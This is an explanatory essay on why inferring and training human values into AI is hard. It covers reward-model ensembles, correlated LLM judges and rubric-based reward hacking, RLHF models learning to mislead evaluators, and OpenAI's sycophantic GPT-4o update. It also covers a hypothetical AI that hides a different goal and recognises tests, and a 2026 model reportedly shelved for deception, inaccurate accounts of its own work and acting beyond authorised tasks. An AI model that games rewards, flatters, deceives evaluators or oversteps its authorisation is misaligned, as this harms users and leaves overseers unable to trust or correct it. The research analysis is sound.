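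A reward and its negative are harder to tell apart, because adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it. Simplicity therefore doesn't help us decide whether someone wants a thing or its opposite, though it does help us choose between theories of planets or molecules. To rule out reversed wants, we need only the mild assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. But their choices can't confirm that assumption, and it doesn't determine how large their more ordinary errors are.

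### What assumptions and other evidence can add

Most methods assume a particular planner. Rawat and Rust note that economics and machine learning both treat people as rational apart from random shocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the assumed model of choice is false, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's real one. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2022 that a false model of behaviour almost always leads to a false reward.

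Suppose the gym-goer books the gym 73 per cent of the time when the system works and 50 per cent when a coin decides. An observer who thinks that tomorrow counts half as much to him as today will conclude that a day at the gym is worth 2 to him. If tomorrow really counts only a quarter as much, the day is worth 4. The observer won't find the mistake by watching him for another year, because the same wrong weight enters every calculation, just as Millikan's wrong figure for the viscosity of air entered the calculation for every oil drop. The observer might find it by trying a setting with a longer delay.

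*Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns the connection between behaviour and reward from examples, without assuming that people choose well or that they err in a particular way. However, the reward in each example must already be known. Researchers know it for simulated agents because they set it themselves. For people, somebody would have to judge what each person really wanted, and the method would reproduce that judge's mistakes.

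Sometimes an observer can examine the process behind a choice as well as the choice itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, with a hand that only one of his possible hands can beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These opposite wants produce the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

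People would ordinarily just ask Alice, or wait to see whether she regretted the call. Formally, what she says is more behaviour, so it helps only with a further assumption, such as that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption seems reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for caution. Changing the order of survey questions changes the values people report. In one study of a famous puzzle about rational choice, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

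Stated wishes and regret are most useful when their errors differ from those of the original choice. A craving affects a smoker's decision to light a cigarette but probably has less effect on what he says about it the next morning. But if he wrongly believes that smoking is harmless, that belief will affect his choice, his stated wish and whether he feels regret, and all three will agree.

People disagree about these assumptions less than the theorem might suggest. They judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation alone, and hope that a small set of these assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. But people who share an assumption can all be wrong, and assumptions vary between cultures. Americans and Indians, for instance, explained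 the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Inferring values is also difficult because a system that acts on its guesses about people can change what they choose, whereas weighing a steel beam doesn't change its density. If the system shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may infer that they really like the product. A system rewarded for satisfying the wants it infers could gain more reward by pushing people towards wants that are easier to satisfy.

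### From knowing values to having them

Even if an AI overcame all these difficulties, it would have only a true belief about what people want. Rob Bensinger of MIRI and a writer who uses the name 1a3orn have discussed online whether training can also make it care.

Bensinger restates Yudkowsky's claim that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at wrong preferences. He thinks this is why the complexity of human values matters. Developers can give an AI a good model of an economy by supplying sound methods of reasoning and some basic knowledge, from which the AI can work out the rest. He sees no such shortcut for making it care about some complicated state of the economy, because good reasoning doesn't lead to any particular preference.

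1a3orn answers that this depends on what the developers choose to penalise. A loss function can cover conduct as well as predictions. If half the examples in training and testing reward the AI for doing the right thing, the loss function penalises a wrong preference as much as a false belief, and the AI should learn to act in ways people like. 1a3orn suggests Bensinger might respond that this works for simple systems but not for those that do complex things far outside their training.

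Bensinger accepts that training can apply some pressure towards a chosen goal. He imagines developers who want an AI to play Atari games well and to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The AI might instead want to calculate digits of pi, and believe that making diamond is the best way to do that, perhaps because its programmers want diamond. It would behave just like an AI that wanted diamond, so training would not correct its goal. Getting better at one Atari game also tends to help with others, but it doesn't make the AI care more about diamond. If training partly succeeds, so that the AI likes carbon atoms, that doesn't lead it to adopt the rest of the goal, whereas an AI with half of the abilities it needs will tend to want the other half. He adds that developers can't penalize an AI for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

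1a3orn's reply focuses on the half-learned goal, arguing that as an AI improves, both its remaining mistakes and the feedback become finer. An AI that has learned not to lie, but not that it may lie to Nazis, will be penalised for refusing to do so and learn the exception, much as a simulated walker learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk properly. 1a3orn also objects to the idea of a natural pull towards abilities that is independent of the training method. In 1a3orn's view, developers control every adjustment that training makes and can reward behaviour as sensitive to human morality as they like.

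1a3orn seems right that the mathematics of training doesn't limit correction to beliefs. But in the imagined training set, the world supplies the answers to the predictive half, while designers and raters supply the answers to the half about conduct. A million examples of good conduct may therefore come from very few independent sources. Finer feedback can correct an AI that is too strict about lying because the people giving the feedback already know the exception, but it can't correct a fault that they all share or can't see.

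The pi example is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with the AI in the person's place. Developers see only what the AI does, and a strange goal combined with a suitable belief fits that behaviour as well as the intended goal does. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an AI's behaviour also only partly reveals its beliefs. Observing the AI in more settings could help, such as one in which it could calculate pi without making any diamond. This would help less if the AI recognised the test and expected that continuing to make diamond would serve its goal better later. The example doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an AI. Reasoning from pi to diamond every time takes extra work, and training may favour the more direct goal of making diamond.

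### Whether alignment or ability extends further

In 2024 Beren Millidge argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. His case rests on the optimists' point that people already have preferences about things nobody knows how to do. An AI that has learned those preferences can ask someone, or act cautiously, whenever it is unsure. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises his case together with Quintin Pope's.

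Steven Byrnes, who wrote the summary, tries to reconcile the two sides partly by asking how much the AI does without supervision. He says progress in any field requires people or machines to produce ideas, select the better ones and build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Millidge's argument looks strong if people take part in each round of an AI's work, because they can judge each new possibility as it appears. But an AI that runs through many rounds by itself may acquire ideas and options that no feedback covered.

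To illustrate the second case, Byrnes replaces evolution with a designer who built human beings 100,000 years ago to leave plenty of descendants, tested them in the Africa of the time, and has left them alone since. The drives she gave them still work, but people have invented things like ice cream and video games, and the drives no longer serve her purpose. Developers have an advantage over her because they can watch their systems run.

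Byrnes doubts that this advantage will last. He thinks people who expect AI to multiply their output tenfold are already assuming that it will work without a human at each step. An AI might also invent new ways to satisfy its own motives, as people did with ice cream. One reader of his review replied that today's models learn from court judgments, philosophy and millions of personal stories, which specify human values in far more detail than a few drives do. The reader also expected abilities to grow gradually enough for developers to correct each generation of models. Byrnes answered that good results from supervised systems can't show what will happen once systems learn and invent on their own. He thought this change had not yet begun when he wrote in 2025.

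He also considers giving AIs human-like social and moral drives and then accepting whatever they come to want, as each generation of people does with the next. Developers wouldn't have to specify the right values in advance, but they would have to get the drives right. He doesn't think current training does this by default, and he remains mostly pessimistic.

Byrnes also argues that an AI that faithfully did what people wanted might still be unsafe. Researchers study dangerous viruses in ways that he thinks risk catastrophic leaks far out of proportion to the benefits, and government officials fund some of that work. An AI that tried to talk them out of it could not be getting its judgement from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the AI couldn't tell from the officials' behaviour alone whether they want the research despite the danger or have misjudged the danger.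 It would need to know which is true to tell whether carrying out the work or arguing against it would help them.

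## Several raters and several reward models

Developers mostly show people two answers and ask which is better, rather than trying to infer values from behaviour. To guard against mistakes, they can ask several people, train several reward models on the choices, or have several AI models act as judges. These are direct attempts to give value feedback the redundancy that, according to the argument about channels, it lacks.

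### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from thousands of these choices to give each answer a score *r*. Developers adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the first answer leads by 1 point, raters should choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95 per cent. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At first the answers usually improve. But the chatbot gradually moves towards kinds of answer that the raters never saw, and some of these score higher than they should. From then on the score can keep rising while the quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or *reward hacking*.

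An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, usually by taking the average or the lowest. Suppose five reward models each give a sound answer 0.6. They give a flawed answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.2, because the fifth overrates it. The flawed answer has the higher average, 0.8, but its lowest score is 0.1, so an ensemble that uses the lowest score picks the sound answer. A third method, subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, also works here if the penalty is large enough. If all five reward models overrated the flawed answer and gave it 3.2, none of these methods would help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges carries information about their individual errors but none about an error they all share.

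### Two early tests

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three methods. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. For each of 46,000 prompts, they used these scores to pick the better of two answers, then trained much smaller reward models on the choices. Human raters typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so in some runs the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the choices. The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples.

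The researchers then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the quality of the chosen answer by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but using the average did not when labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, even the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for straying too far from the original model.

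This test favoured ensembles because the reward models had no systematic human bias to learn. The wrong labels were noise, and the stand-in for the raters was also used to judge quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on choices made by people. They first pretrained a language model five times with different seeds. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a network learns from a huge amount of text. They then turned each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

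One task was to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often the highest-scoring summary beat one from the original model.

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs, averaged | 90% |

Reward models from one pretraining run start from the same internal representation of language, and fine-tuning only modifies it. When one of them overrated an answer, the others from that run tended to overrate it too, while those from other runs scored it much lower. The judge in the table was a larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors. Tests with a judge that was not trained on those choices showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

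Even when the reward models in an ensemble came from different pretraining runs, they shared flaws. After the chatbot was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Using the lowest score, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, was worse overall than the other methods.

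The lists are the most surprising case, because the raters had shown no sign of preferring them. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the answers they chose and the answers they rejected. The reward models had introduced a shared error that wasn't in the feedback. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble captures uncertainty about borderline cases, but that its models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers are far from the training data.

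### How much an average can remove

Suppose that *k* scorers are equally good, that the variance of each one's error is *σ*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding scorers shrinks only the second term. With *ρ* = 0.5, five scorers leave 0.5 + 0.1, or 60 per cent, of the variance of a single scorer, and no number of scorers leaves less than 50 per cent. Since the typical error is the square root of the variance, even an unlimited number would reduce that error by less than a third. As with the forecasters earlier, dividing 1 by the expression in brackets gives the number of independent scorers to which a group is equivalent. Five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones.

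Variance measures only the part of the error that scatters around its average. If every scorer has the same bias *b*, the average squared error is

$$b^2+\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

and adding scorers doesn't reduce *b* at all. If *b* and *σ* are both 1, the figure is 2 for one scorer, 1.6 for five with a correlation of 0.5, and never less than 1.5.

A judge's bias is harmful when it favours some answers over others. If a judge adds a point for every extra paragraph, for instance, a chatbot in training can raise its score by writing more paragraphs. A bias that raised every score equally would be harmless, because the ranking of answers would stay the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore splits a judge's score into the true reward, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as a rise in the average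 bias during training. Averaging the scores of more judges reduces the noise, which may make it easier for the chatbot to find a bias the judges share.

Biases that point in opposite directions can cancel. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained programs that fill in missing parts of pictures. One reward model favoured bright light, complex composition and vivid colours, and another favoured the opposite. An ensemble that included both had preferences between the two and gave the best results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on average, improving its scores also improves the true reward, and uses this to explain why ensembles help. Averaging reward models can bring their scores closer to the true reward only by removing errors that the models don't share.

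Training many reward models is expensive, which pushes developers toward less independent ones. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in a final scoring layer or a small set of added parameters. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' findings about pretraining, these members are likely to share many errors.

### Panels of model judges

Developers increasingly replace or supplement reward models with language models that judge answers directly. But models from different companies are not independent channels, as their shared wrong answers showed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how this affects a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority label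 counted as correct.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected from independent judges. Kohli tried more sophisticated weightings of the votes, but the stable methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Keeping only the best judge from each family also made the panel slightly less independent, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

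Other panels show a similar loss. The second row below comes from a test in which judges chose the better of two answers. This test is the closest of the four to value feedback. *SynthAVE* (2026) used its panel to check labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choice of answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
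| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

A panel worth two or three independent judges can still do better than any of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. In Kohli's test on choosing answers, however, the best judge was right 95.5 per cent of the time and the panel 92.7 per cent. The studies also differ on how much more independent judges are when they come from different model families. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped much more than rewording the prompt. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05 between the two correlations, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the judges came from different companies.

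These figures describe judges marking a fixed set of answers, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with the verdicts of a group of judges as the reward. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with one judge. The model had apparently found ways of writing that scored well with all the judges. The researchers could detect this because the problems had known answers.

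### Written scoring rules

Another way to divide up the judgement is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause, give the dose and advise seeing a doctor. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The same judge usually marks every criterion, so a rubric of twenty criteria does not usually provide twenty independent checks.

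In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
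| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but it made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied what it required without stating it, or merely addressed the right general topic. A second judge like these would therefore probably have missed many of the same faults.

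The rubrics caused a further problem. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and under 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Adding judges who applied the same rubrics would not have fixed this.

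Mahmoud and colleagues did not establish that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, and their panel of models could make errors of its own. Researchers have begun to test remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training.

### Errors that people make

Most reward models rely on human raters, who make several kinds of errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, and found that identical content had received ratings across the whole scale. Some of these people may have had no real preference about a routine greeting and just picked a number. Errors like that mostly average out. Ratings also depend on the order in which people see the answers and what they compare them with. If everyone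 sees the answers in the same order, it causes an error that all the raters share, but developers can turn that error into noise by shuffling the answers.

Errors that make a bad answer look good are harder to remove. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such errors worse. Models either answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 words or word fragments and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Experienced evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 for each program, and earned more when they were right. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly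 relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

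The models' accuracy barely improved. They had learned to invent convincing quotations and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the models' training, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

The programming figures also suggest that the evaluators' errors were strongly correlated. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program worked. If two evaluators' verdicts had been related only through whether the program worked, the correlation between them would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. It was actually 0.63. The evaluators probably ran similar simple tests and missed the same bugs.

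In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the experiment. The reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The model in training was given so little of it that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

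In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that many companies also shorten texts during training. The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. These evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training, but the size of the effect is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. In its marketplace test, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top rating after RLHF, while empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common.

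The repair Chandna and colleagues made is consistent with the argument about channels. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the passage, being right became a good way to score highly. Wen and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less. Both tasks had facts to check against, but a rater judging whether an answer is kind or fair has no passage to consult.

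### Different kinds of rater

People may still be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the standard of correctness was the majority view of the same hundred people, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about errors common to people in general.

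Recruiting raters from different cultures or professions should help with errors shared only within a group. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a profession and 0.2 between professions. Averaging ten raters from one profession leaves 55 per cent of a single rater's error variance, while averaging five from each of two professions leaves 40 per cent. Averaging one rater from each of the two professions leaves 60 per cent, the same as averaging five from one profession.

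The groups of raters have to differ in something that affects whether they notice the error. Pharmacists would notice a wrong dose in a confident answer that impressed other raters, and the gap between the two groups' ratings would alert developers to the problem. But an invented quotation from a book that no rater has time to open would fool pharmacists and lawyers equally.

Disagreement can also come from different values, in which case neither group is making an error. Raters from two countries may differ on whether a grown daughter should give up her job to look after her parents. Giving both groups the relevant facts can help distinguish this kind of disagreement from a factual one. Raters who see the correct dose should come to agree about the medical answer, but they may still disagree about what the daughter owes her parents after seeing all the facts. The test isn't conclusive, since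 people can keep believing a factual mistake after seeing the evidence, and some disagreements about values depend partly on facts.

Ordinary reward models discard this information. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, its score will be about 0.4 higher than the other's. The gap is the same whether every rater finds the choice nearly even or 60 per cent strongly prefer one answer and 40 per cent strongly prefer the other. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will tend to give the majority's answer in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, developers have to record who gave each rating.

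## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI drew on several kinds of feedback when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update did well on most of the company's checks, but four days after the release began, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered people. The updated model also agreed with people's doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

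On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither account includes figures for any of the tests, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of the results.

### What went into the update

OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning, using some scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others for whether users like it. The April update changed how ChatGPT used feedback and memory, and added fresher data. It also included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

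A simple model shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the total score is a weighted average of the main signal and the thumbs signal, with weight *w* on thumbs:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\times\text{main} + w\times\text{thumbs}$$

An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from thumbs. A flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs (*w*) | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
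|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1 to it. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, so developers who tested them separately would see no problem. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, and the company called its own explanation an early assessment.

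### What the checks found

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways before releasing it. One was offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions the company runs without involving users.

| Check | Result before release | Would a pleasing answer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | Unclear, but none of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reported no problem | Probably not, since most concerned malicious users |
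| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Yes |
| Expert testers | Some disliked the new tone, and some felt that the model was slightly off | Less so, because they also had written principles to judge by |

The trial added the least evidence. OpenAI judged it by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so a good result was likely whatever else had changed. For much the same reason, physicists who used Millikan's value for the electron's charge to calculate an X-ray wavelength, then used that wavelength to calculate the charge, would have got Millikan's value back.

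The offline and safety evaluations were unlikely to detect sycophancy because they contained no specific test for it. Similarly, observations of slow planets in weak gravity did not show what was wrong with Newton's law. Some researchers at OpenAI were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made their work part of its release process.

The expert testers spend a lot of time talking to each new model. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Unlike many users, they presumably weren't looking for comfort or praise. People at the company had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. Yet none of the testers explicitly identified it as the problem.

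OpenAI then had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were enough to stop an update that had good test results and users liked. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the trial over the testers. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, estimating that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at. It points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one.

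The users' approval should have counted for much less than the testers' doubts. Suppose that one update in ten is flattering and that users like 90 per cent of updates, flattering or not. Testers, meanwhile, feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flattering updates and 20 per cent of the rest. The users' approval then leaves the chance that an update is flattering at one in ten, because they would probably have approved either way, while the testers' unease raises it to one in four.

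Those figures are invented too, and OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had expressed doubts about all five, their doubts in April would have been much weaker evidence of a problem.

### How the fault came to light

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

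Users had complained, and some of the examples were alarming. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT provided them. By 30 April, several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had contacted Willison.

Users liked the update in the trial but exposed its fault after release, probably in part because so many more people were then using it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong, a trial with 5,000 conversations would more likely than not contain no such case, while 500 million conversations would contain about 50,000. OpenAI has not said how large its trial was. It also judged the trial by aggregate figures, which a few terrible conversations would hardly change.

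Once the update was public, people could also read one another's conversations. Someone who reads ChatGPT's praise for a stranger's bad idea isn't flattered by it, and so can judge the answer more impartially. Such readers may have helped persuade OpenAI that the update was flawed, but OpenAI didn't say which complaints or measurements persuaded it.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as a reason to block a release even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It admitted it had not focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

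In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers people enjoy at the time and regret later. It would help less with someone who has come to depend on flattery and is still satisfied a year later.

### Why raters reward agreement

About eighteen months before the update, Sharma and colleagues had looked for this bias in the choices that developers use for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they analysed part of a collection in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers. They labelled the answers on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. In outline, their model is

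$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_{23}x_{23})}}$$

where each *x* records how answer *A* differs from the other answer on one feature, and each *β* is the weight that people give to that feature. Before looking at the data, Sharma and colleagues treated every feature as equally likely to help or hurt an answer.

The study found that, other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs and also favoured truthful answers. These preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, and the choice then depends on which is stronger. If agreement had a weight of 0.3 and truthfulness 0.2, for instance, people would choose a false answer that agreed with the user over a true one that didn't 52 per cent of the time. Even that small an advantage can matter, because training repeatedly reinforces whatever raises the score.

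More recent work suggests that the bias is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest when agreeing with the user was appropriate. The study concludes that how much such data encourages agreement depends on the subject, how open the user is to correction, whether the claim is valid and how the raters did their work.

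The same study describes two other results from 2026 by Cheng and colleagues. They compared preferred and rejected answers in four collections and found slightly more social sycophancy in the preferred ones. They also found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about relationships with other people. Someone who trusts bad advice is less likely to complain about it, so user feedback may fail to correct it.

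A small average preference for flattery can hide a large one in a particular kind of conversation. Suppose raters have no preference for flattery in nine-tenths of a collection, but choose the flattering answer 70 per cent of the time in the remaining tenth, which concerns personal advice. Over the whole collection, they choose it only 52 per cent of the time. But a chatbot can easily tell a question about a marriage from one about a spreadsheet, so it could learn to flatter people only when they ask for personal advice. The worst reported answers from GPT-4o came from personal conversations, although nobody has shown that it learned to give them this way.

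OpenAI now measures some related harms before releasing a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model of September 2026, includes a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses deliberately difficult examples, so the scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

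### How much the episode supports the argument

The thumbs ratings and the trial agreed because both depended on what users enjoyed. More ratings of that kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. The argument about channels implies this result for values. Here it happened in a released product, whereas the results on reward-model ensembles and on evaluators misled by convincing answers came from experiments.

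Some testers had doubts about the update before its release, the public recognised the problem within days, and OpenAI reversed the update about a day later. At least one source of feedback on values therefore did not share the users' bias, and OpenAI could have acted on it before the release. The testers' doubts are evidence against the view that all feedback on values fails together.

OpenAI probably corrected the update quickly largely because nearly everyone recognises flattery, and users could compare the new version with the one they had been using a few days earlier. If the same change had been spread over five updates, they might have got used to it. Sharma and colleagues were writing about sycophantic assistants in 2023, but that milder flattery had not led to any comparable withdrawal.

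The correction also depended on human judgement, which correcting a false belief often doesn't. A wrong figure for the density of steel will ruin a crane regardless of what its builders care about. When ChatGPT praised hunger, it gave the user what they had asked for, and no prediction failed. Other people considered the answer a mistake because they cared about the health of someone with an eating disorder. A fault they couldn't see or didn't mind would have stayed in the product.

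### The release OpenAI cancelled in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar decision and made the opposite choice. After internal tests, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either matter.

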